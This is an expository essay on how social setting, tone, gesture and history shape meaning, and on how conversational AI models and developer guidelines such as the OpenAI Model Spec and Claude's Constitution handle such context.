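# Context beyond the words in conversational AI: social setting, non-verbal cues and history

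## What counts as context beyond the words

The context of an utterance is whatever surrounds it and affects what it means or which reply would fit. Linguistic context is the surrounding language, such as the question that came before or the earlier sentence a pronoun points back to. Extra-linguistic context is the rest, including the place and occasion, who is listening, the speaker's tone and gestures, and past events that still affect how people hear each other. Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text how to continue a text. The model's input includes the earlier turns of a conversation, but it lacks most extra-linguistic context unless somebody writes it down, which people seldom do for things everyone in the room can see.

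*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) surveys research on culture in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It splits extra-linguistic context into three kinds. Situational context is the setting of the exchange, such as a school, a hospital or a wedding. Non-verbal context covers signals such as a hand gesture or a tone of voice. Historical context consists of past events that changed a group's values or its use of language, such as the colonisation of Hong Kong.

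The survey makes this division in a few lines, without argument, and the parts differ more than its list suggests. A social setting, such as a hospital, surrounds the conversation. It includes the occasion, the roles and the audience as well as the building, so a consultation and a birthday visit on the same ward are different settings. Tone of voice is produced with the words, and one could fairly count it as part of the message. History, such as colonisation, is not present in the room and works through what the people there remember, expect or resent. These differences matter in practice for a machine, because a microphone picks up a tone and a camera picks up a ward, but no sensor registers a past event such as the 1842 treaty by which Britain acquired Hong Kong Island.

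### Where the idea comes from

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski introduced the phrase "context of situation" in 1923, after fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea. He had translated a canoeman's boast word for word, and the result was close to nonsense. To understand it, a reader needed to know about the sailing expedition and the rivalry between crews. Half a century later, the American linguist Dell Hymes turned this idea into a checklist for observers of speech, covering the setting, the participants and their purposes, the norms, and the "key", his word for the tone of a remark, such as serious or mocking.

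Hovy and Yang (2021) brought this tradition to NLP in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*. They drew on Michael Halliday's systemic functional linguistics, which studies how language serves its functions in social settings and descends from Malinowski through the linguist J. R. Firth. They also drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, under which speakers normally tell the truth, give as much information as needed, stay relevant and speak clearly. A hearer who notices a speaker openly breaking these norms looks for some other meaning. From these two theories, Hovy and Yang derived seven social factors: speaker, receiver, social relation, context, social norms, culture and ideology, and communicative goals.

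They use "context" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean the language, medium, occasion and topic. The people and their relationship count as separate factors, and none of the seven factors is specifically about history. They rated context among the hardest factors to deal with, because social context is "almost always extralinguistic" and NLP had concentrated on learning from text alone. A later position paper, *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies* (2024), likewise lists "in what context" as one item in a longer definition of social factors, so the scope of the term varies between papers.

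### Indexicals, common ground and the scoreboard

Philosophers of language have more exact concepts for some of this context. The simplest is the indexical, a word whose reference shifts with the occasion of its use, such as "I", "you", "now" or "here". "Is there a pharmacy near here?" means the same thing in Lagos and in Leeds, but even someone who knew every word of English could not answer it without knowing where the speaker was.

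Common ground, a broader notion that Robert Stalnaker developed in the 1970s, is the set of propositions that the participants in a conversation take each other to accept. Stalnaker treated a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If the common ground contains the propositions p₁ to pₙ, the worlds still open for discussion form the context set C = p₁ ∩ … ∩ pₙ. A speaker who asserts q proposes shrinking C to C ∩ q, and the proposal takes effect unless somebody objects. For example, a nurse who tells a colleague, "The second scan was clean," adds a proposition about the second scan and takes for granted that there was a first.

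If the colleague had never heard of a first scan, she will probably accept one without comment. David Lewis called this accommodation, a central idea in his 1979 paper "Scorekeeping in a Language Game". He compared a conversation to a baseball game with a scoreboard. The score is a list of parameters, such as what the participants presuppose, how precise they need to be, and whom a word like "everyone" covers. Which remarks are acceptable depends on the score, and each remark can change it. At a committee meeting, "Everyone has signed" may be true of the people at the table. If someone then mentions the treasurer, who is abroad, "everyone" includes her too, and the same sentence is no longer acceptable.

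Philosophers still disagree about which parameters belong in the conversational score, and about whether a conversation has one shared score or one for each participant. Chatbots give a concrete example of the second dispute, since a person who types "here" while standing in a kitchen may wrongly assume that the chatbot shares the scene. The formal models describe what happens to the score once it has entries, but they do not explain how a machine should obtain entries that nobody put into words, such as the rain two friends can both see or the baby they can both hear.

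### Two uses of context

Context helps a hearer work out what a speaker meant. In an example from *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023), one person asks, "Do you want some coffee?" and the other answers, "It's late." The answer is a refusal if the person answering hopes to sleep and an acceptance if they have to stay awake, so the hearer needs an idea of what that person wants. Sarcasm requires a similar inference. In an example from Hovy and Yang, a person says, "Take your time, I love waiting for you." A hearer who recognizes that this is almost certainly untrue can infer the complaint.

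The other use of context is to choose a fitting reply, even when the meaning is clear. If a child asks where the sun goes at night, Hovy and Yang point out, an answer based on Newton's celestial mechanics would be correct but useless to a child. In their other example, a person says they have never smuggled live animals in their underwear. Saying this unprompted would arouse suspicion, but it is a reasonable answer to someone who has just asked about a hidden parrot. Schlangen makes the general point that who is party to an interaction, and who is not, determines which behaviour is appropriate.

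A system can understand a request and still answer badly, because context also affects which response is appropriate. For example, someone in a shared living room might ask a voice assistant to read out a message from a clinic. The request is clear, but whether reading the message aloud is a good idea depends on who else is in the room. This is harder to judge when separate audiences merge into one, which sociologists call context collapse.

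### Context windows, world knowledge and culture

Extra-linguistic context is easy to confuse with a language model's context window, which is the limit on how much text, sound and images the model can process at once. A larger window can hold a longer transcript, but it does not add information about the user's surroundings, such as whether they are typing from a funeral.

Schlangen distinguishes general world knowledge, which a speaker brings into a situation, from what the speaker has to pick up there. If someone is asked to "put the poster up on the wall," they know from world knowledge that the poster should stay there afterwards, but they have to learn from the room itself that there is a roll of duct tape on the table that would do the job. Language models have absorbed an enormous amount of world knowledge, but it cannot replace information about the particular situation.

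Schlangen also separates the situation in which people are talking from the situation they are talking about. A user who writes "At the funeral my uncle made a joke" is talking about a funeral, probably from home. A user who whispers a question to a phone during the service is at a funeral and needs a short, quiet answer, but has not said where they are.

Culture is the hardest of the three to separate from context. Liu and colleagues define culture as the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that emerge from human interaction within a society, and they treat context as one of its elements. Hovy and Yang instead list context and culture as separate items. A rough test is that people carry culture from one occasion to the next, whereas context belongs to the exchange at hand. For example, the custom that guests take off their shoes is part of culture, while the fact that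 a particular guest has a leg in plaster is part of context. History can belong to both, since past events help shape a culture and also become context when they affect how the people in an exchange interpret each other's words.

### What a chatbot receives

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which in text are typically words or pieces of words. The user's message is only part of this sequence, and ordinary software around the model assembles the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Its jobs include constructing the prompt, tracking the state of a task and managing the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that usually comes from the company offering the chatbot, and the user usually does not see it.

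A system prompt can describe much of the social setting. For example, "You are answering patients on a hospital's website" specifies a place, two roles and an audience. Some products also keep notes from earlier conversations and insert the relevant ones as text, so a remark from March about a bereavement may be in the input in May. Some accept images and sound as well. Systems that transcribe speech and pass only the words to the model differ greatly from those that feed it the sound itself in encoded form.

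A model can receive a fact about the scene as a signal, such as a photograph or a voice, or as a verbalised cue, which is a non-verbal or situational fact that someone has written out. For example, a parent might type, "My daughter is six and wants to know where the sun goes at night." The parent has already done the difficult work of describing the situation, but whoever writes a cue also chooses what to mention and may misjudge the scene. Without a signal or a cue, the model can only guess from the wording.

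### One sentence in several settings

Someone might tell a woman from Hong Kong, "You people speak good English." Britain ruled Hong Kong until 1997, and English was its only official language until 1974.

If the speaker is an examiner in an oral test, judging English is the speaker's job. "You people" is an indexical phrase, and here it may refer to the four candidates on the bench. On that reading, the sentence is a clumsy way of announcing their result. A guest at a dinner party has no such job, and nobody has asked for an assessment. If the listener is the only person from Hong Kong at the table, "you people" can hardly mean anyone but her compatriots, or some larger group to which the guest has assigned her.

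Tone can also change what the line means, even though a transcript would be the same. An examiner who says it mockingly at the end of a bad test means the opposite, and the candidates can infer this, as Grice described, because the statement is openly untrue. When the dinner guest says it mockingly, the target is harder to identify. It might be her accent or, if the two are old friends who have both heard the line too often from strangers, it might be the strangers.

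The remark may do harm even if it is sincere, because of the history behind it. Praise for her English can presuppose that she wasn't expected to speak it well, when she may have had all her schooling in English, under a government that brought the language with it. Lewis's idea of accommodation applies here. If she says "Thank you", the presupposition enters the common ground unchallenged. If she says "So do you", she keeps it out but dampens the mood at dinner. Other people with the same background would hear a plain compliment, so the history makes this reading possible but not certain.

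Suppose a woman from Hong Kong is complimented on her English at dinner, and later types the remark into a chatbot to ask what the speaker meant. The model's training text will have included a lot about British rule in Hong Kong, but her message leaves out where she is from, where the remark was made and how it sounded. Adding those facts would help the chatbot interpret the remark, but wouldn't settle how she should reply, which also depends on her relationship with the speaker. A reply suited to an examiner who will mark her again next month may not suit a guest she need never see again. A chatbot can also make this kind of remark itself. If a writing assistant praises her English unasked, it takes on an examiner's role that she didn't give it.

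### How little the early research covered

For their survey, Liu and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers published in the leading computational linguistics venues from 2020 onwards for words such as "culture", "social", "moral" and "norms". They collected 336 papers and kept 127. Their table of resources (datasets and similar material) lists nine papers under context, all of which also appear among the nineteen entries under "norms and morals". Context came into this literature largely as a by-product of work on norms, the shared expectations about acceptable behaviour in a given situation.

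Going by their descriptions of their data and tasks, none of the nine labels or tests gesture or history. They mostly record the social setting, in writing. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) has the most elaborate scheme, recording 155,000 norms with fields for the setting, the environment, people's roles and attributes, and their behaviour. Drinking coffee, for example, is fine for a customer in a café but unexpected from the barista on duty or from a child in a classroom. Agreement was limited even with this much detail, and a majority of outside evaluators marked only around half of the entries as fully correct. The researchers attribute such disagreements to differences in the annotators' backgrounds. One annotator, apparently familiar with a Cambodian New Year custom of honouring ancestors, marked the behaviour as normal, while another, who did not know the custom,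 marked it as unexpected.

*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives each of its 9,258 Chinese dialogues a location, a role relationship, a topic and a norm. ChatGPT wrote all but 512 of them. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), Rao, Jiang and colleagues generated circumstances that make an act better or worse. For example, lighting a fire is acceptable "at a BBQ" but much less so in a field of dry grass. The training data in *MoralDial* (2022) are discussions in which simulated users and a dialogue system explain and revise moral views.

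One of the nine, *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), measures how much the setting helps. It collected 12,000 seven-sentence stories and trained a classifier to tell moral actions from immoral ones. On test items chosen to contain few give-away words, the classifier was right 79% of the time from the action alone, 88% with the relevant norm added, and 92% with the situation and the character's intention as well. The last gain, of four points, is modest, though the norm may already have supplied much of the information the situation would have added.

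Moghimifar, Qu and colleagues (2023) came closest to studying non-verbal cues in *NormMark*, but they kept only the words. Their 13,074 segments of Mandarin dialogue included some from audio and video recordings, which they transcribed with speech recognition. The F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 39.5 to 44.2 out of 100 when the model carried over linguistic context from earlier turns. The researchers suggested that audio and visual features could improve the results.

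Gesture does appear elsewhere, but described in words. *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023) includes advice, extracted from a Chinese question-and-answer site, that one may pat a bereaved person on the back. A model can learn that sentence without having to recognise a pat. History appears only in a footnote and a warning. In a note to *Social Chemistry 101*, a catalogue of 292,000 rules of thumb, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) remark that calling the police on one's neighbours might be worse if the neighbours are African American, because of racial profiling. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) warn in *ProsocialDialog* that dominant norms have been used to justify the oppression of minorities. Their warning concerns how to build such a dataset, and their description of its 58,000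 dialogues includes no test based on it.

Some of this gap comes from how the search was done. None of the search terms concerned gesture, speech or colonial history, and researchers on those subjects often publish elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also left out papers that only probe or analyse existing models, and they did not intend a systematic review. Still, this was the part of the field where people were building material to make language models socially competent. Researchers within it were still complaining in June 2025, when Yang, Hovy and colleagues described "relatively limited progress" in getting social awareness into models in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*.

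## Why a conversational model should use such context

A conversational model should use extra-linguistic context in some conversations because, without it, a reply can go wrong in three ways. The model can mistake what the user meant, understand the user but answer in a way that doesn't fit the situation, or do harm with correct information. Other requests don't depend on such context. Someone who asks a chatbot to convert 40 miles into kilometres should get the same answer at a funeral and in a classroom, and a model that looked for context would only waste the user's time.

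### Misreading the user

The argument from meaning has two premises:

1. To help someone, a model has to respond to what they mean.
2. The words of a message often fit more than one meaning, and only the situation shows which one the user has in mind.

If both are true, a model that ignores the situation will sometimes help with the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". World knowledge should be enough to prevent that mistake, but a model can't use it to tell whether this user wants last year's invoices archived or thrown away.

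The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind defend the second premise in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They imagine a user who feels bad about politics in the Middle East and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot suggests doing "whatever makes you feel better". Taken literally, "whatever" includes bullying a colleague, but most hearers would take it to mean things like talking to a friend, because they share unstated assumptions with the speaker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count these assumptions, along with gestures, tone and cultural conventions, among the things that give an utterance its meaning.

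Theorists disagree about how much context helps determine a sentence's literal content and how much it helps the hearer draw inferences afterwards. The hearer needs context in either case, so the argument still holds. The benefit is limited, though, because a model that knows nothing of the situation will in effect assume a common one, and for common requests it will usually be right. Its mistakes will affect people whose circumstances are unusual in the training text. For example, a user in Melbourne who asks for a Christmas menu may get one designed for a cold day.

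Many users state the context that matters in their prompts. In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) give the example of a prompt that tells the model to be a historian of trade routes, names the topic, and asks for plain language suited to a high school student. They describe such a prompt as both an utterance and a substitute for shared context. Between people, context builds up gradually as each side reacts to the other, but a person writing a prompt has to set it all up in advance.

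Nobody can write down everything relevant to a request. Sterken and Kirkpatrick borrow an example from the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that people told to "cut the cake" reach for a knife and not a lawnmower. No speaker would think to specify the knife, and the list of similar things one might specify is endless. Users may also not know what is relevant. A person who asks how long it is safe to go without food may not know that their medication affects the answer, and people who don't know this are the ones who most need to be told.

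Still, stated context has advantages. The user controls it and can correct it, and the model can't mishear a tone or misjudge a setting that the user has described in writing. For an email to a landlord, two sentences of explanation are usually enough. The objection is a good reason to rank what users state above what a model infers, but it doesn't show that the model can disregard everything they leave out.

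The argument from meaning concerns the user's situation, so it also answers the objection that a chatbot is not really a participant in the conversation and has no shared situation to take into account. Sterken and Kirkpatrick themselves hold that language models lack genuine intentions and are not situated in a context as people are, which would leave common ground with only one party. But a pharmacist on the telephone isn't in the caller's kitchen either, and still has to find out whether the person who swallowed the tablets is a child. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take no position on whether AI systems could have minds, and intend their claims not to depend on the answer.

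The objection does restrict what a model can properly say. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a standard classification of utterances into five kinds, and a chatbot is well placed to make only some of them. It can state facts and give advice. Expressions of feeling are more doubtful, because they imply that the speaker has the feeling. To promise to help if your bicycle breaks down, a chatbot would have to remember the promise and have some way to keep it, and declarations such as pronouncing a couple married require authority. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still think a therapy chatbot may say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the patient understands that they are talking to a chatbot. So a model can take into account that a user is at a funeral, and answer briefly and gently, without claiming to grieve.

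### Replies that do not fit

Even when the meaning of a message is clear, a good reply has to suit the situation, the roles of the people in it and their culture. A model that can't tell one situation from another will therefore give some replies that are accurate but out of place.

Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, developed the second step at length in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, usually without calculating the consequences first. The theory builds on an older idea from political science, that people in effect ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this one. Leibo and colleagues treat the answer as a kind of pattern completion, in which the brain continues the present situation in line with earlier ones.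 Communities maintain these patterns through approval and disapproval, so the patterns differ between groups and change over time. No single standard of behaviour therefore suits every AI system, because jokes that are appropriate from a comedy-writing assistant would be inappropriate from a customer-service agent.

This is a plausible account of how people come to find behaviour fitting. It doesn't by itself give a developer a reason to make a model conform, because communities also approve of things they shouldn't. The developer also needs an argument that connects what people expect with what a model ought to do.

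Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make that connection through the purpose of a conversation. They treat conversation as cooperation and ask what the cooperation is for. Grice's norms apply broadly, but what it takes to satisfy them depends on the aim. They work through three domains:

- **Scientific discussion** aims at explaining, predicting or controlling things in the world. Its norms include fit with the evidence, consistency and simplicity, which can pull against each other. They also shift within science, since a journal article needs citations and precision, a school textbook may simplify, and colleagues talking over coffee can trade hunches.
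- **Democratic debate** aims at letting people who disagree live and decide things together. Its central norm is civility, and it leaves room for claims about needs and identities, where sincerity matters as well as factual accuracy.
- **Creative storytelling** aims at original work and self-expression. Truth matters much less there, and a character may make promises and express feelings that a chatbot should avoid in its own voice.

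Whether a chatbot should correct a sentence can depend on who said it and where. "The river remembers everyone who drowned in it" is a mistake in a hydrology report but would work as the opening of a ghost story. If a bereaved mother said it at a public meeting about flood defences, a chatbot summarising the meeting would be wrong to correct it.

Conforming to conventions of civil speech can be a problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that these conventions vary with culture and history, and that caste-based, racist and patriarchal societies have demanded elaborate displays of respect from the people at the bottom. They propose aligning models with the values civility should serve, which are respect, tolerance and consideration, and only with the conventions that genuinely express them. This principle is sensible but hard to apply. Korean has forms of address that encode age and rank, and a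 chatbot that dropped them on egalitarian grounds would be rude. Someone has to decide whether a convention expresses respect or subordination, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave this to further research and public participation.

They also propose "context construction and elucidation" for cases where the user doesn't know which norms apply. The chatbot supplies the missing context as part of its answer. If a student asks whether a theory is true, for instance, the chatbot might say that its answer is the textbook version and explain what a specialist would add. The chatbot then doesn't have to guess silently or ask a string of questions, and the student learns something about how scientific claims work.

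Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposal is less helpful when the model lacks the context. They describe what to do once the domain of a conversation is known, but say little about how a system would recognise it. They accept that real conversations mix domains, as political satire does, and that the audience, its familiarity with the subject and the balance of power also matter. They focus mainly on written English, which leaves out most of what tone of voice and facial expressions convey.

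### Correct answers that do harm

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long they can go without food. If it answers that a day without eating does little harm as long as they keep drinking water, that is correct for most healthy adults. But someone who injects insulin could act on that answer and collapse from low blood sugar, and someone recovering from an eating disorder might take it as encouragement not to eat.

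The premises of the argument from harm are that developers should prevent harm they can foresee and reasonably avoid, and that the harm an answer does depends partly on who receives it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of advice supports the second premise. On their account, advice is right only if it serves ends that the listener has reason to pursue, whereas the truth of a statement about the weather doesn't depend on who hears it.

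A little notation shows where context enters. Let m be the message, s the setting, and i each kind of person who might have sent m in s. If h(r, i) is the harm that reply r would do to a person of kind i, the expected harm is

H(r) = Σᵢ P(i | m, s) × h(r, i).

Suppose that one in a hundred people who ask a general chatbot a question about fasting inject insulin, while on a diabetes clinic's website sixty in a hundred do. The question and the reply are identical, but the risk to insulin users counts for sixty times as much on the clinic's site. A developer would weigh this risk against the expected benefit, worked out in the same way. The model can take the difference between the sites into account without identifying anyone, because one line about the clinic in the system prompt is enough to change the probabilities.

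Requests about fasting are easy to handle because a sentence about insulin protects the people who need it and takes everyone else a few seconds to read. Other requests are harder. A person who asks how to see a spouse's location on a phone may be looking after a husband with dementia who wanders off at night, or may be stalking a wife who has moved out. Adding a warning to the instructions would not protect the wife, but refusing outright would leave the carer without help, so the model needs more context before it can answer well.

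A model that uses context may give people different answers, and one might object that this is unequal treatment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal. If one of two children is dying of a disease that merely makes the other uncomfortable, he argued, a parent doesn't show equal concern by flipping a coin for the last dose of medicine. By that standard, a chatbot can warn only insulin users without treating anyone as less important. The objection is much stronger when a model relies on an accent or a surname, which may be poor evidence of what a person needs. That risk, like the risk to privacy, is a reason to ignore some cues.

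Asking is often better than guessing, as with the request about the spouse's phone. A model has to notice that something important is missing before it can ask, so asking also uses context. But a parent with a choking baby needs instructions at once, and a user whose violent partner is in the room may be unable to answer honestly. Often the model can state its assumption and go ahead, for example by beginning, "For a healthy adult who takes no medication". The argument from harm is compatible with any of these approaches, but not with answering as if the listener could make no difference.

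### A checklist, and whether models can meet it

Sterken and Kirkpatrick's CONTEXT-ALIGN framework lists eleven requirements for a conversational model, based on the theories of common ground and conversational score. The requirements fall into four groups by task, though Sterken and Kirkpatrick present them as a single list.

| Task | Requirements | Example from Sterken and Kirkpatrick |
|---|---|---|
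| Follow the conversation | Interpret context-sensitive words; manage common ground; update the conversational score; track topic and structure | "We should go there" makes sense only if someone has mentioned a place |
| Work out what the user is doing | Draw pragmatic inferences; keep ethical rules from needlessly obstructing communication | "Why would anyone believe the earth is flat?" may be a rhetorical question |
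| Repair misunderstandings | Take up corrections smoothly; notice breakdowns and ask; let users check the model's view of the context | A user wants an apology to a boss to be formal, and also casual because they are close friends |
| Separate and connect situations | Cope with collapsed contexts; remember earlier conversations | A billing question gets an answer about the software bug discussed earlier |

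Most of the paper's eleven requirements concern language, so a model could do well on many of them without any information about the user's surroundings. Two deal directly with those surroundings. To interpret context-sensitive words, a model must know, among other things, who the user is and where and when they are speaking. To cope with collapsed contexts, it must infer or ask about the intended audience and its norms. The paper mentions tone and gesture only in passing, as ways people clear up misunderstandings, and none of the requirements is about past events between groups.

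Sterken and Kirkpatrick also argue that the design of current models may make full success impossible. They are "inclined to think that these limitations are insurmountable in principle", but add that they might be wrong. Their main evidence is the models' limited memory. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the oldest part drops out, and the model may lose track of who "he" refers to or contradict its own earlier advice.

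The short context window was a serious constraint in 2023, when the standard version of GPT-4 could hold about 8,000 tokens, or some forty minutes of talk. By 2025, several commercial models accepted a million tokens, or roughly eighty hours. Products also carry notes from one conversation to the next. Losing the start of a conversation is no longer the main problem for most users.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick anticipated such remedies and argue that they create a dilemma. A model with too little context loses track of the conversation, but because it receives everything as one long string of tokens, the more it retains, the more easily it mixes up separate situations. A user who once discussed philosophy with a chatbot might find philosophical references in the plans for a beach holiday.

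The danger is real, but it seems to be a problem of selecting the right context, and people face it too. A doctor who treats a neighbour has to avoid mentioning the consultation when they chat over the fence. Software can label the parts of a long string by date, source and audience, and the dilemma doesn't show that a model couldn't learn to follow those labels. Sterken and Kirkpatrick report no experiments, and their examples of failure are only illustrations. At least one is out of date. They wrote that a user can't get a model to be sarcastic without jailbreaking it (tricking it past its safeguards), but chatbots now commonly adopt a sarcastic tone on request.

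Sterken and Kirkpatrick also object that training gives a model one fixed character, whereas a professor can joke at a conference dinner and be formal in a lecture. Much of that fixity is a company's choice, not a technical limit. Some of it is worth keeping, because users have reason to want the same honesty in every setting. Even their example of a justified exception, a doctor who withholds a terminal diagnosis out of compassion, is disputed. Many doctors would now say this wrongs the patient, though families in some countries still expect it.

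Two parts of their criticism are stronger. The first is that a longer context window doesn't provide what they call pragmatic anchoring, the grounding of an interpretation in a shared perceptual or social setting. A microphone or camera can supply some of that, so the limit comes more from a product's inputs than from language models as such. The second is that information isn't shared just because the model has it. A stored note that a user's father died in March is available to the model, but it becomes common ground only if the user also takes it to be part of the conversation. A user who has forgotten mentioning the death may be shaken if the model brings it up in a reply about train times.

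### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI addressed this problem when it revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new text's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, so the revised text covers appropriateness as well as meaning and harm. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

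OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section, "Consider context carefully", on memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. The German trade publication KIberblick gives the fullest account of it in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A model should not use context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the chance that the information is out of date, has been misread or would reach the wrong audience. It should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, and it has to keep what users told it separate from what it inferred about them. Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, which addresses the objection about stated context.

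According to the section, the model should also state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. In one example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. In another, a woman who has told the model she is pregnant later wants help with a message to colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. KIberblick reports that OpenAI calls the principle "contextual integrity", meaning that information suited to one setting may be out of place in another. Users can also ask how the model used context and should get a complete and accurate answer, much as Sterken and Kirkpatrick recommended.

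OpenAI tries to avoid two errors in handling unstated needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a purely literal model fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may suggest that a user will regret an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Newsroom America reports that the model should approach questions objectively by default and may take a side if someone asks it to, but not because it has inferred what the user would like to hear.

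Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model anything about difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits that description. It would be harder if the woman wanted help asking her manager for less travel. The pregnancy may be her best argument, so the model would have to decide whether to mention it to her privately before writing a draft that leaves it out.

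Voice gets less attention. Earlier editions of the Spec had some advice for spoken conversation, such as on interruptions and keeping replies short. The 2026 revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style follow what people prefer. Neither KIberblick nor Newsroom America mentions a rule for what a model should do when a speaker sounds frightened or slurs their words.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses directly in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-access Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to goals and standards that users haven't stated. Since Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given context and choosing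 the best overall policy for responding to them. This method is close to the weighted sum above. Anthropic also asks Claude to adjust to signs that a user is a minor, without drawing conclusions about age from weak evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a model should go beyond the literal words and that there should be limits on what it infers. OpenAI is more specific about where information may go, while Anthropic is more specific about how to answer when the sender is unknown. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter than either company's document and mainly list outputs to avoid, with allowances for educational, documentary, artistic and scientific purposes.

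OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a user who wants to know whether a chatbot will avoid mentioning a pregnancy in an email still has to test it.

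## Social setting: where a conversation happens and who is present

A social setting consists of the place, the occasion, people's roles and the audience. The place may be a room, a street or a group chat. The occasion is what people are there for, such as a lesson or a funeral. A role is a position with its own duties and permissions, such as nurse, patient or host. The audience is everyone who hears or reads the exchange, including people nobody is addressing.

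The best answer to a question can depend on the place, the occasion, the roles of the speakers and the audience. Suppose a student nurse, revising alone at home, asks a chatbot, "What happens to a body after death?" She needs the physical changes in order: the skin pales, the body cools, and the muscles stiffen within hours. If she asks from a hospice where she is training, a good reply also mentions that the hospice will have its own procedure to check. If she asks at home on the evening her grandfather dies, she probably wants to know about the death certificate and the undertaker. If a nine-year-old asks a school's homework helper, it is enough to explain that the body stops working and can't feel anything. If the student nurse is revising at home with a device that reads its answers aloud, and a newly widowed neighbour is sitting at the table, she still needs the physical facts, but the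 device should show them on the screen instead.

In ordinary life these parts occur together, so people use one to guess the others. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1959) observed that people expect to find only certain kinds of person in a given setting. They also read clues from a stranger's conduct and appearance, and sometimes apply what he called "untested stereotypes". For example, a hospital visitor might mistake the surgeon at the bedside for a nurse because she is a woman.

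A chatbot has fewer clues and can make the same error. If its system prompt mentions a hospital's website, the user is probably a patient or a relative. The prompt is much weaker evidence about the occasion, since people visit such sites both to book a routine blood test and in a crisis. It gives no evidence about who else is reading the screen.

### Context collapse

Goffman compared social life to the theatre. People perform differently "frontstage", for instance in a meeting, and "backstage", over drinks after work. They also try to keep their audiences apart, which Goffman called "audience segregation" (ReviseSociology, *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, 2016, a teaching summary of his book). A teacher who is strict in class and silly at karaoke isn't deceiving anybody, but she would rather her pupils didn't see her there.

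Walls and distance used to largely keep audiences apart. In *No Sense of Place* (1985), Joshua Meyrowitz argued that radio and television had removed this separation between social situations. His example was Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power activist, who spoke in one style to Black audiences and in another to white ones. On television he had to pick one, and he alienated white viewers by keeping the style he used with Black audiences.

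In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Alice Marwick and danah boyd (2010) extend the argument to social media and describe context collapse as the flattening of several audiences into one. They asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts and received 226 responses from 181 people. Some pictured an ideal reader much like themselves. Others wrote with a "nightmare reader" in mind, usually a parent, a partner or a boss, and avoided subjects that might upset that person. Marwick and boyd call the outcome a lowest-common-denominator effect, in which people post only what their widest circle will find harmless.

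People sometimes avoided subjects that were not secret because of who would see the post. One respondent kept family problems and relationship rants off Twitter but thought Facebook was a suitable place for them. Marwick and boyd did not try to recruit a representative sample, so they can't say how common each habit is, but their examples show how an uncertain audience changes what people write.

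Context collapse is also a problem for the theories of common ground and conversational score. Sterken and Kirkpatrick cite the philosopher Karen Lewis, who argues that people posting online can't tell what they can take for granted, because each possible audience brings a different common ground. They also quote Lucy McDonald, who compares this situation to a baseball game in a park full of other ball games, where each game has its own scoreboard and nobody is sure who is playing in which.

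A chatbot might serve a classroom, a clinic and a family through the same interface. A tweet reaches several audiences at once, but the chatbot replies to each user separately, so the pupils never see what the patients read. The contexts collapse in the input instead, because messages from all three settings look alike and the model has to answer without any indication of which norms apply.

The right answer to "How does the pill work?" depends on the setting. In a biology lesson, the answer is about hormones and ovulation. At a clinic, the person asking may have vomited an hour after taking a pill and want to know whether she is still protected. In a family that shares a chat history, the person asking may be the mother or her fourteen-year-old daughter, and the others can read the reply.

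A model that wrote for the nightmare reader would tell all three to speak to a doctor or a trusted adult. That advice would offend nobody, but it would teach the class no biology and would be redundant for the patient, who is already at the doctor's.

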